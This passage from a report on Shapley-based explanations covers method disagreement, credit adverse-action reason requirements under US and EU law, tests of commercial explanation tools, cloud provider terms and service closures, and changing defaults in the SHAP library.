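Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and the results can conflict even when each method is working as intended. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often run into disagreements. Most worried when the methods produced different top features, ranked the features in a different order or gave the same feature opposite signs. Almost none worried about differences in the numbers, because they knew the methods use different scales.

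Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including Kernel SHAP, LIME and four based on gradients. The amount of disagreement varied widely:

- News articles: for most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words appeared in the same place on both lists.
- Images: LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top regions, on average.
- Criminal defendants (COMPAS): methods agreed more often on which features were in the top five than on their order. But the dataset has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three.
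- German credit applicants: disagreement was generally greater than on COMPAS, perhaps because there are 20 features to rank.

For the retailer's fraud model, which has 111 features, Jesus and colleagues found that SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their top six features on average, or about three. An analyst who switched from one to the other would see roughly half the list change.

Sampling error cannot explain all of the disagreement between methods. On COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP on every coalition, so its scores were exact for the chosen reference data. The methods often disagree because they measure different things. In the toy loan model, for example, the clean record scores 0 against the high earner, but a method that measures sensitivity to changes would give it credit. Both scores are correct, and a data scientist can choose between them only by deciding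 what they want to know.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations for a COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and one gradient method in 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, they said that LIME or SHAP suited tabular data better.

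Choosing an explanation by intuition is risky for anyone looking for faults, because it favours the one that looks least surprising. Theory is a better reason, but a theoretically sound method may still not answer the user's question. Krishna and colleagues also asked how people handled disagreements between explanations at work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, half relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two suggested measuring how faithfully each explanation matched the model. The group was small, but nobody described an established procedure.

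*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This could reduce confusion for users, but methods can agree without being right, as the statistical test and SHAP did on the faulty ages. For an important decision, changing the disputed feature and running the model again would be more useful.

### From experiments to cloud dashboards

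Most of these studies used the SHAP library or an interface built for the experiment, so they provide only indirect evidence about managed services. The fraud results probably apply best to companies that pass a short list of features to staff, as Zopa's data scientists did with Clarify's output. The analysts in the fraud experiments had exact Tree SHAP scores for a tree model, and their decisions were still not measurably better. Scores from Clarify or Vertex are estimates with sampling error, so there is no reason to expect them to help more.

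Participants in Kaur and colleagues' survey saw the SHAP library's own plots, so the errors they made in reading them are directly relevant to customers who move from a managed service to that library. The exact percentages don't apply to Clarify's bar chart or the numbers that Vertex returns. Microsoft's dashboard is even harder to judge from these studies because it shows SHAP scores alongside other tools, and the combination might help where SHAP alone does not.

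*Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) comes closer to the experience of using a cloud console. Ten novices and ten experts used a tool that produces Kernel SHAP and two other kinds of explanation without programming. The researchers measured usability and satisfaction, not whether participants made better decisions. The medical findings suggest that customers will have to add their own interpretation for clinicians, because cloud services return feature names and scores without explaining what they mean clinically.

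Companies can test whether explanations improve their own staff's decisions. As in the 2022 fraud experiment, they could compare decisions made with the score alone, the score and a real explanation, and the score and a list of random features. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85%, they would need about 900 cases in each condition. A lender could use old loan applications, but it knows the outcomes only for people it approved, so it would learn little about whether explanations help staff recognise applicants it wrongly refused.

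## Shapley scores as legal reasons for a decision

A US lender that refuses a loan must give the applicant specific reasons or notice of the right to request those reasons. This duty, set by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. A lender that uses a machine learning model can take these reasons from Shapley scores, but the scores must then meet a legal standard.

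### What US law requires

*Comment for 1002.9* is the official interpretation of Regulation B's rule on notices by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation. It requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal and to describe accurately the factors it considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one whose link to creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant, such as the age of a car. The CFPB sets no number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help. Lenders need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can give "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

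A list of Shapley scores covers only the model's part in a decision, and some reasons come from outside the model. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, the refusal letter must name the bankruptcy. If the model puts an applicant in a borderline band and an employee then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both stages.

The interpretation describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a credit score. The lender can cite the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if it produces results substantially similar to either.

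These rules fit traditional scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. Because a scorecard is additive, a factor's Shapley value is the applicant's points minus the group's average, and ranking factors by Shapley value gives the same reasons as the CFPB's method. In a model with joint effects, a factor has no points of its own to compare, and Shapley values are a natural way to extend the method. This is a good legal argument for using them, but the interpretation doesn't mention Shapley values or explain what "substantially similar" means for a model with joint effects.

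### From scores to a letter

A lender can turn attributions into a refusal letter in five steps:

1. Choose the comparison group.
2. Calculate the applicant's attributions against that group.
3. Discard the features that helped the applicant and rank the rest by how much they hurt.
4. Match each remaining feature, or group of related features, to a standard phrase, known as a reason code.
5. Put the top reasons, usually no more than four, in the letter.

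Suppose the lender with the toy loan model refuses anyone who scores below 50. The applicant with a low income, a clean record and heavy debts scores 30 and is refused. Applicants with a low income, no clean record and no heavy debts score 50 and just pass. Suppose also that 70% of applicants are high earners with clean records and no heavy debts, 20% are those who just pass, and 10% have the same profile as the refused applicant.

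| Comparison group | Income | History | Debt | Reasons in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just pass | 0 | +10 | −30 | Debt |
| All applicants | −24.5 | +2 | −16.5 | Income, then debt |

The CFPB accepts both groups, yet one produces a letter that doesn't mention income and the other a letter that puts income first.

Sampling can also change the letter. In the German Credit example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, two runs for a fictional applicant called Alice had no top-three feature in common. The features that counted most against her were the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan in one run, and her savings, checking account and credit history in the other. The model scored all six features, so each letter would list only real factors, but at least one would probably leave out a principal reason.

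The fourth step depends on the lender's judgement. Regulation B comes with a sample form that lists common reasons, including "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". That phrase would be wrong for the toy model, which uses income but not the amount requested. The problem is worse for larger models, because a lender may have to compress information about hundreds or thousands of features into four phrases.

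### What the CFPB said about complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that the duty to give reasons is the same whatever technology a lender uses. A lender that doesn't understand its own model cannot use this as a defence. An endnote states that methods that explain a model after the fact approximate the model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". SHAP is one of these methods.

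In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to rely on the reasons on the sample form when they are inaccurate or not specific enough. In one of the circular's examples, as summarized by the law firm BH Law PLLC, if a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, with no replacement for either. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) counted 67 documents withdrawn that day and explained how consumer lawyers can still use them in court. According to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the agency said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final".

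Most of what the circulars required is still law, because they largely quoted the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation. The CFPB amended Regulation B with effect from 21 July 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern other matters, including the end of liability for policies with a discriminatory effect. In August 2026, the official interpretation still required accurate reasons based on factors the lender actually scored. The main loss is the explicit warning about after-the-fact explanations. A lender that sends inaccurate reasons still breaks the rule, but no current CFPB circular requires it to validate the method that produced them.

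### The best case for the practice

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) make the most careful case for the method in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. All of them worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo. They begin with a refused applicant and an accepted one whose predicted risks differ. The lender has to divide that difference among the features.

Nair and colleagues calculate each feature's contribution for two features by averaging over the two orders in which the features can change, then extend the method to more features. The result is Baseline Shapley, the single-baseline method that Sundararajan and Najmi prefer. A lender can therefore justify the formula to a regulator without game theory. The calculation is exact, with no sampling, and Nair and colleagues consider it practical for up to about 20 features.

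The test used simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features each. The model was a neural network constrained so that, for example, more late payments could never lower the predicted risk. In this test, it predicted defaults slightly better on new data than an unconstrained network. The lender refused anyone with a predicted default risk above 25%.

One refused applicant had a risk of 86%. The four features with the highest scores were the number of accounts at least 30 days late (31% of the difference), the amount past due (29%), the age of the applicant's oldest credit product (27%) and another count of late accounts (17%). Three of the four reasons in a letter would describe late payment. Nair and colleagues combined the ten features into five groups and recalculated the scores. Late payments then accounted for 76% and credit age for 30%, with small offsets from the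 other groups. These two reasons are easier to understand and depend less on how the model divides weight among overlapping features.

The choice of comparison is less convincing. Nair and colleagues discuss several options, including the nearest point at which the applicant would pass, but say that their method works with any reference point. Their example used a composite applicant with a default risk of only 1.6%. Another refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%, just above the limit. On the log-odds scale used for the scores, this applicant was 0.22 from the limit and 3.24 from the composite. More than 90% of the difference that the scores explained was therefore between the composite and the limit, a range where everyone is approved. Comparing the applicant with people who only just passed would come closer to explaining the refusal.

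### Choosing among people who just passed

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that this choice also allows for different reasons. They simulated credit records, trained a boosted-tree model and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 who had only just passed, and repeated the experiment five times. For each comparison, they sorted the features into the same six groups and calculated each group's exact Shapley value.

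Sudjianto and Burakov chose the 50 people in two ways, either at random from those who had just passed or by picking those most similar to the applicant according to the model. The main reason for refusal differed between the two methods for 32% of refused applicants. Errors in the trained model mattered much less. When they replaced the model with the true formula behind the simulation and kept the same 50 people, the main reason changed for about 7%.

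The table shows an applicant chosen to illustrate a particularly large change. This person had one seriously late account and was using 53% of the available credit on cards and similar accounts. Positive scores count against the applicant.

| People compared | Share with a late account | Average share of credit used | Late payments | Card debt | Length of credit history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
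| Random near-passers | 54% | 53% | +1.87 | −0.07 | +0.40 |
| Most similar near-passers | 100% | 27% | +0.61 | +1.14 | 0.00 |

Card debt doesn't count against the applicant in the comparison with the random group, because that group used just as much of its available credit. Everyone in the second group has a late account, so late payments explain less of the decision and card debt becomes the main reason. The CFPB's interpretation doesn't specify whether a lender may limit the comparison group to people who resemble the applicant.

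The last column shows that a stated reason can also mislead the applicant. Length of credit history was the second reason in the first comparison, even though the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old. Sudjianto and Burakov built the simulation so that short histories reduce risk for people who use a lot of their credit. But a letter need not explain how a factor counted against someone, so it could just list "length of credit history", and most readers would assume that theirs was too short.

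Sudjianto and Burakov also point out that a group's score doesn't show which field to name. The card debt group, for example, includes the balance, the limit and the share of the limit used, and each suggests a different phrase. A lender generally can't get a group's score by adding up the scores of its features, because the group's Shapley value when it joins as one player can differ from that sum. Customers of a cloud service that returns only feature scores would have to calculate group scores themselves.

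### Tests of commercial tools

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested tools that companies sell to lenders. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, collaborated on the study with researchers at Stanford. They used US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017 and several models, from a simple logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. The seven participating companies were specialist firms such as Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, not the large cloud providers.

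Five of the companies named four drivers of the decision for each of 3,000 rejected applicants, all with a predicted default risk above 10%. The researchers added four open-source tools. No one knew the true reasons, so they used indirect tests:

- They looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on the four drivers. If the model would approve many of these lookalikes, something other than the four drivers must have mattered.
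- They moved the four drivers in a favourable direction where possible and measured how far the predicted risk fell.
- They counted how many of the four drivers two tools had in common for the same applicant and model.

The table gives average results for the complex models.

| How the tool chose the drivers | Lookalikes the model would approve | Applicants approved after the change | Drivers shared by two such tools |
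|---|---|---|---|
| Highest SHAP scores toward default (4 tools) | 4% | 13% | 1.8 of 4 |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | 3% | 0.3 of 4 |
| Four random features | 33% | 2% | not applicable |

SHAP did well on the first test. The model nearly always rejected other applicants who shared the four drivers SHAP identified. Changing these drivers also reduced the predicted risk more than changing the features most closely correlated with them, so they weren't merely proxies for those features. LIME was barely better than chance on the complex models. On the logistic regression, however, LIME beat SHAP on the second test, with 16% of applicants approved after the change, compared with 9% for SHAP.

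Two other SHAP tools did worse because they ranked features by absolute value, which mixes features that helped the applicant with those that hurt. The model would have approved roughly a fifth of the lookalikes for these tools, compared with 4% for the tools that kept only harmful features. The open-source tools did about as well as the commercial ones, so using the scores correctly mattered more than buying a product.

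The results for agreement are less reassuring. Even the four best SHAP tools agreed on fewer than two of four drivers on average for the complex models. Sorting features into 14 broader types, such as credit utilisation or severe delinquency, raised this to only 2.25. Two lenders with the same model could therefore send the same applicant noticeably different letters, even if both used SHAP as recommended.

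Blattner and colleagues conclude that some tools can reliably identify features related to a rejection. This is the best evidence in favour of SHAP for this purpose, but the researchers could not test how lenders turn drivers into the wording of a letter, because the data provider had masked the names of some features. The tests also compare tools with each other and with chance, so they cannot show that the four drivers were the principal reasons the law requires.

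### European rights to an explanation

European law requires a different kind of explanation. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of a negative automated credit assessment. She requested the logic behind the assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law.

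The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

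A bare list of attributions would probably fall short, because it shows which data counted most in a comparison but not how the company used them or what would have changed the result. A lender could follow the court's suggestion more directly by changing the applicant's data and running the model again. Scores from a surrogate have a further weakness, because they describe a procedure that the company did not apply.

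The EU's AI Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers of these systems to give the organisations using them enough information to interpret the output. Shapley scores could help a bank interpret the output, provided that the instructions also explain the comparison data, the estimation error and the limits of the scores. Article 86 gives the person affected a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Shapley scores might supply some of the main elements, but they do not show the system's role, such as whether an employee could overrule it.

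The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements for uses such as credit scoring, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest. The proposed delay did not cover the part of the Act that contains Article 86, but it did cover the rules that define high-risk systems, the only systems to which Article 86 applies. A lender therefore needs to check the Act's current text before relying on either date.

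Financial supervisors also care about explanations because they expect banks to understand the models they use. *Managing explanations*, a 2025 paper by staff of the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, lists inaccuracy, instability and the risk of misleading users among the drawbacks of techniques such as SHAP. It also suggests that supervisors could accept less explainable models if they perform better, as long as banks add other safeguards. On this view, a SHAP report is one piece of evidence about a model and cannot replace testing and human oversight.

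### A reason is not advice

One purpose of the US rule is to help people improve their chances. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB noted that applicants who know the reasons for a decision can correct mistakes in their records or try to improve their credit status. An applicant can correct a mistake knowing only the name of the factor, but improving their chances, which researchers call recourse, requires knowing what change would be enough.

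In the toy example, income ranks first when the applicant is compared with all applicants. But the applicant could pass just by clearing the debts, which would raise the score from 30 to 60. Someone who read the letter as advice might spend a year looking for a better-paid job instead.

Blattner and colleagues tested recourse by asking companies for changes that would get each rejected applicant approved within 12 months. For the logistic regression, the suggestions worked for 80% of applicants on average. For the XGBoost model, they worked for only 36% and took an average of 62 changes per applicant. For the complex neural network, they worked for 27% and took an average of 137 changes. One tool succeeded for 98% of applicants with the XGBoost model, but it suggested 235 changes for each. Another suggested only four changes and succeeded for 7%. Many of the suggested changes were larger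 than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

Complex models make this difficult because each of their hundreds of features has a small effect. Related features also change together in practice, which can help or hurt the applicant. Paying off a credit card may improve several features at once, but an applicant who pays it off with a personal loan may gain much less than the model's response to the lower card balance suggests.

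Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2023) that, for some models, no attribution method can meet two reasonable demands at once. An attribution should provide recourse, meaning that it points each person toward a change that would get them a better result, if one is within reach. It should also be robust, meaning that a tiny difference between two people never causes a sudden jump in their explanations.

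Suppose a lender offers small loans of up to $10,000 and secured loans of $40,000 or more, and refuses all requests in between. Applicants can change their request by up to $20,000. Someone who asks for $12,000 can succeed only by asking for less, and someone who asks for $38,000 only by asking for more. To show both applicants which way to change their request, the attribution for loan amount must have opposite signs in the two cases. If it changes smoothly between them, it must be zero for some request in the middle. That applicant's explanation doesn't show whether to ask for more or less, even though a change within reach would get them a loan.

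The theorem applies to any method that gives one number per feature, so neither a better baseline nor more samples would help. It doesn't affect every model, and a lender could avoid the problem here by giving more than one number. For example, the lender could write to every refused applicant that they should ask for at most $10,000 or at least $40,000. This would be accurate for all of them, and the lender could check both options by rerunning the model.

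## What providers promise, and what makes the method a standard

A lender is responsible for the reasons in a refusal letter even if a cloud service calculated the scores behind them. Providers recommend the scores for this kind of work. AWS lists four uses for SHAP explanations: auditing and meeting regulatory requirements, building trust in the model, supporting human decisions, and debugging. Microsoft recommends its explanation tools for regulatory audits, building users' trust, and determining how trustworthy a system's predictions are. Snowflake says that industries such as finance and healthcare may need stronger evidence that a model gets its results "for the right reasons".

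### Claims and caveats

Debugging has the best support of these uses, because staff can check any idea they get from the scores. A provider could keep its promise to build trust even when the model doesn't deserve that trust, because in the experiments with fraud analysts, explanations raised confidence without measurably improving decisions.

Some of the praise uses words that have a narrow meaning in Shapley's theory. Microsoft calls SHAP "reliable" and credits it with "consistency, accuracy, and fairness", and Snowflake says its approach ensures fairness. These are properties of the formula. They don't mean that an estimate is close to the exact score, that two runs will agree or that the model treats people fairly. A compliance officer would probably read all three words in their everyday sense. Microsoft describes SHAP this way only for text and image models. Its entry for tabular models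 describes the surrogate method and doesn't call it reliable.

Google Cloud is more careful, warning that attributions alone cannot show whether a model is "fair, unbiased, or of sound quality" and telling customers to evaluate their training data and performance measures as well. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's suggestion that customers can judge how trustworthy predictions are by looking at the most important features. Attributions for the toy loan model would list income and debt as the reasons for its output whether its 30-point penalty reflected real risk or a typing error.

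In its introduction to the service, Google Cloud says that attributions can reveal data problems that standard evaluation would usually miss. It also warns that attributions don't always show whether a problem comes from the model or the data, and that people can manipulate them through adversarial attacks similar to those on the predictions of complex models.

### Who bears the risk

AWS's standard contract leaves most of the risk with the customer. In its *Customer Agreement*, AWS (2026) provides its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that they are free of errors or fit for a particular purpose, as far as the law allows. Neither side is liable for lost profits or indirect damage. Liability for other losses is limited to what the customer paid for the service involved in the previous 12 months.

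For Clarify, the most a customer could recover could be very little. In Hardt and colleagues' 2021 test, explaining 100,000 applications cost $6.43. A lender that did this once a month at that price would pay about $77 a year, and could recover no more than that if Clarify alone gave rise to the claim. The customer must also cover AWS's losses from third-party claims about the customer's use of the services, so the lender might have to pay if a refused applicant sued AWS over a misleading explanation.

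AWS (2026) also states in its *Service Terms* that customers who use its machine learning services are responsible for complying with all applicable laws. Such terms are common in cloud computing and are not evidence that the scores are bad. But they mean that AWS suggests "meeting regulatory requirements" as a use without guaranteeing it.

### Error bounds

A provider could support its claims by publishing how far its scores may be from the exact Shapley values. Google comes closest, because Vertex returns an error estimate. AWS documents nothing similar for Clarify's SHAP scores, nor does Microsoft for the surrogate method. Google's documentation also cites a paper on bounding the error of sampled Shapley, but doesn't give a bound for a customer's own scores.

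A general bound is easy to write down. If the service draws m feature orders independently, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, guarantees with at least 95% probability that a feature's score is within this distance of the exact value:

r × √( ln 40 / 2m )

Here r is the difference between the feature's largest and smallest possible contributions across all orders. In the loan example, debt contributes either 0 or −30 points, so r is 30. With Google's suggested 25 paths, the bound is about 8 points, although the typical error is only 3.

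The bound is much less useful when nobody knows how a feature behaves. If the model's output is a probability, a contribution could be anywhere from −1 to +1, so r is 2. Even with the maximum of 50 paths, the score is then only guaranteed to be within 0.38 of the exact value. Reducing that margin to 0.05 would take about 3,000 paths, or some 60,000 predictions per applicant for a model with 20 features.

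This may explain why a provider wouldn't advertise a guarantee that covers every model, but not the lack of ordinary accuracy tests. Tree SHAP can compute exact scores for tree models, so a provider could run its service on such models with public datasets and report the errors. Musco and Witter tested their own estimators this way.

Customers and researchers can run such tests too. AWS lets anyone benchmark its services, but those who publish results must include everything needed to replicate them.

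### An independent test of cloud explanations

Wang, Liu and Huang (2024), in *An Open API Architecture to Discover the Trustworthy Explanation of Cloud AI*, tested explanations for image classifiers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They couldn't see inside these classifiers, so they used a public neural network called ResNet as a stand-in. Five methods produced heat maps of the areas that mattered most to ResNet. Wang and colleagues then hid the rest of each image, sent both versions to the cloud service and measured how much its prediction changed:

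change = | prediction for masked image − prediction for original | / prediction for original

For example, if the service's confidence falls from 80% to 60%, the relative change is 25%. A small change suggests that the highlighted area also mattered to the cloud model.

The results depended heavily on the method. With EigenCAM, the prediction changed by more than half for 64.7% of the images, while LayerCAM caused the smallest changes. The results improved when Wang and colleagues used training images made by mixing patches from different pictures. They interpret this as better explainability, but a model trained on such images may simply cope better with masked ones, even if the heat maps are no better.

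This study shows that outsiders can check explanations of a closed cloud model by querying it. It did not use Shapley scores, tabular data or the providers' own explanation tools, so it provides no evidence about them. FinRegLab's tests did cover SHAP on credit data, but the commercial tools it tested came from specialist firms.

The masking test would be easy to adapt to a loan model. The lender would keep the applicant's value for the top-ranked feature, set the others to their baseline values and query the deployed model. In the toy example, the applicant scores 30. Keeping only income gives 60 and keeping only debt gives 80, so income alone gets closer to the real score. A surrogate that ranked debt first would do badly on this test, even if its predictions matched the deployed model's for nearly every real applicant.

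### Three meanings of "standard"

People who call SHAP the standard method may mean only that it is widely used, which it is, since all the cloud platforms covered here offer some form of Shapley explanation. Popularity makes it easier to find staff and auditors who recognise the charts, but it doesn't mean that anyone has checked the method thoroughly. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) presents the first complete proof of how and why Tree SHAP works in the interventional setting, partly to stop people from treating it as "a black box to explain a black box". When the paper appeared, the SHAP library already used the interventional version by default whenever someone supplied reference data.

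"Standard" can also mean that everyone runs the same code. Clarify, Snowflake and Microsoft's dashboard all rely on the SHAP library, but its scores change with the settings. In its advice to customers leaving Clarify, AWS describes the bias measures as "standardized arithmetic" that they can reproduce themselves. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 15 percentage points no matter who calculates it. For explanations, AWS says only that SHAP is "the same engine". Two lenders that use this engine on the same model and applicant can still get different main reasons if they choose different baselines.

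A formal standard is a document that a recognised body has agreed and published. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) produce many of these together. Their TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), on approaches to explainability in machine learning, is a technical specification, which has a lower status than a full international standard. Neither SHAP nor Shapley values appear in the headings in its table of contents. The methods chapter has broad headings such as "Post hoc methods", which covers explanations of models that are already trained.

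The introduction to the March 2025 draft describes the document as a "non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches" that organisations can use to comply with regulations. A lender can choose a method from the list, but its inclusion there wouldn't make its results correct. The draft also leaves open the main dispute over what exact scores mean. ISO/IEC allows an explanation to express either the causes that affected a decision or information sufficient to reach it. Marques-Silva and the other critics of SHAP want explanations to provide sufficient information, while SHAP's supporters accept scores that divide up a difference in the model's output.

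Other parts of the draft are more useful to a buyer. The draft defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet expectations "in a verifiable way" and has a section on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations. An annex on limitations has headings for confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion, all of which are relevant to the user studies.

A formal standard for Shapley scores would need to specify at least the comparison data, how to fill in absent features, the acceptable sampling error and the units of the result. Without these rules, a lender's statement that it uses SHAP identifies the family of methods but doesn't give an auditor enough information to reproduce any score.

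### The closures

Google deprecated Vertex Explainable AI on 16 March 2026. The service still works but gets no new features, and Google will turn off its programming interfaces on 16 March 2027. Google Cloud suggests open-source libraries such as SHAP and LIME as alternatives. For lenders, SHAP looks like the better choice, because LIME barely beat chance on FinRegLab's complex credit models. Vertex can also explain a prediction by finding similar training examples, which neither library does.

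Amazon closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, and AWS will keep working on security and availability but plans no new features. AWS calls this status "maintenance". In April, it gave several other services the same status and promised to keep operating and supporting them (AWS, 2026). Clarify has no shutdown date. The Customer Agreement normally requires AWS to give at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function that a customer is using.

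Microsoft had already removed a smaller feature, the explanation charts for automatically built (AutoML) models. Smith (2025), in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio*, asked on Microsoft's support forum why the charts had disappeared. A moderator replied that Microsoft had retired them on 15 March 2025, having announced the change 18 months earlier, and recommended the Responsible AI dashboard. That dashboard excludes AutoML models, so customers like Smith may have had no direct replacement.

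Neither Google nor Amazon cites problems with Shapley explanations as a reason for the closures. Both recommend SHAP as a replacement, and both still offered Shapley scores in their data warehouses in the summer of 2026, so they probably had not lost confidence in the method. AWS's closure notice uses stock wording that also appears in its *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* and *Debugger availability change*, both with the same closing date. Debugger is a tool for inspecting how models train.

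The closures look more like part of a broader effort to retire services. Tarre (2026) reported in *AWS adds Claude Sonnet 5 as it trims older services* that AWS had changed the status of a wide range of services. InfoQ (2025) attributed an earlier round of changes, to more than 20 services and features, to consolidation and low adoption. Low adoption may also have contributed to Clarify's closure, but AWS hasn't said so. Google's list of deprecated services includes several older machine learning products, some of which Google has replaced with its Gemini models.

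### What customers take over

AWS tells customers to install the SHAP library and run it with sample code that AWS publishes. Installation takes one command, but customers take over most of the work that Clarify did for them.

| Task | With Clarify | With the SHAP library |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison data | Clarify generates a baseline if the customer supplies none | The customer supplies it, though some tree models can do without |
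| Running the model | Clarify starts and deletes a temporary server | The customer's own code queries the model |
| Records | Clarify writes results to the customer's storage | The customer decides which results, settings and versions to keep |
| Drift alerts | Model Monitor compares rankings on a schedule | The customer sets up the schedule, the comparison and the alert |
| Software updates | AWS manages them | The customer chooses and tests each version |

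Monitoring will probably take the most work to replace. AWS suggests combining five of its services with MLflow, a tool for recording the settings and results of machine learning experiments. Customers can then write a better alert, such as one that tracks the size of each feature's average score instead of its rank.

AWS advises customers to keep Clarify's reports, scores and monitoring files if they need them for compliance or audits, and says they can otherwise delete the folder. It doesn't list the baseline or the job's configuration among the files to keep. A lender that kept only the listed files might be able to prove that income scored −35 for an applicant, but not whom it had compared the applicant with.

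Customers who still have access to the old service can run both systems on the same cases before they switch. Clarify customers should get similar scores if they use the same baseline and number of samples. Vertex customers may not, because Vertex's estimates come from different algorithms. For a tree model, they can calculate exact scores with Tree SHAP and see which system's estimates are closer.

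### One library with changing defaults

The SHAP library changes often. Its *Release notes* list nine releases between March 2025 and May 2026. Some changes can alter scores or their meaning even if the customer's model, data and code stay the same.

According to SHAP's documentation, version 0.47.0 changed a default in Kernel SHAP so that the estimator selects the top ten features and gives the rest a score of zero. Earlier versions used a different selection rule, and applied it only when they had sampled less than 20% of the possible coalitions.

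Suppose a model adds up 12 features, and each raises an applicant's score by 1 point over the baseline. The correct attribution for each feature is 1, which the old default would return. Under the new default, two features get 0. The attributions must still add up to 12, so the other ten features get about 1.2 each. The total would still be correct, so checking it would not reveal that two features with a real effect were given none.

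A reader of the release notes could easily miss this change. The developers announced the plan in January 2019 and carried it out in March 2025, but the "Breaking changes" section of the notes for version 0.47.0 lists only an unrelated warning about an old bar chart. Customers can override the default only if they know about it.

In the current version of SHAP, Tree SHAP uses interventional filling if the customer supplies background data, and otherwise relies on the training counts stored in the trees. A data scientist who forgets the background data therefore gets a different kind of explanation instead of an error message.

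The units also vary. Scores for an XGBoost classifier are in log-odds by default, while those for a scikit-learn random forest are in probabilities. A score of 0.5 in log-odds raises a 50% risk to about 62%, but a 5% risk to only about 8%. If a lender switched from one type of model to the other, its scores could change scale even if the features affected decisions as strongly as before.

In version 0.45.0, the developers changed the format of results for models with several outputs. The library used to return a list with one table per outcome, so a program could take the second item to get every applicant's scores for default. In the new format, the second item contains the second applicant's scores. Some programs would crash, but others could attach the wrong scores to an applicant.

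Errors in the library can affect many companies at once. Version 0.47.1 fixed incorrect scores for tree models with missing data under newer versions of scikit-learn. Missing values are common in credit records, and any service that used the affected combination would have returned the same wrong scores. Two providers that agree may therefore be running the same faulty code. Some faults are obvious because they produce an error message. Snowflake warns that this happens with one combination of SHAP and XGBoost versions, and tells affected customers to upgrade Snowflake's software or use an older version of XGBoost.

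The library also depends on people who have no contract with its users. Version 0.42.0 came more than a year after 0.41.0 and brought in many changes from a copy that community members had maintained separately. In 2024 the developers appealed for more maintainers. The project now looks healthier, with more than 30 first-time contributors to the May 2026 release. But a bank that needs stable results for years should stay on one version and treat each upgrade as a change to its system.

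Small examples with known answers make good upgrade tests. For the toy loan model with the high earner as baseline, the library should return −35 for income, 0 for history and −15 for debt. Testing the 12-feature model would reveal the new Kernel SHAP default, which the toy model is too small to show.

### What openness gains

Customers who run the library themselves can choose a method that suits their model. A lender with an XGBoost model can use Tree SHAP instead of accepting Kernel SHAP estimates. It can also calculate the joint effects of pairs of features, group overlapping columns, or explain the model's errors instead of its predictions, as Lundberg and colleagues did with the hospital data.

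The library's code and bug records are also public. Anyone can read how it treats missing values, look up when a bug was fixed and check whether old scores need recalculating. Version 0.52.0 added a message that appears when the library has used only a sample of the user's background data, because sampling affects the comparison behind every score.

An outside expert can also rerun an explanation, given the model, the applicant's data, the reference rows, the settings and the version number. If a refused applicant disputed the stated reasons three years later, a lender that had kept all five could show how it reached those reasons. The expert could also try another reasonable set of reference rows and see whether the main reason stayed the same.
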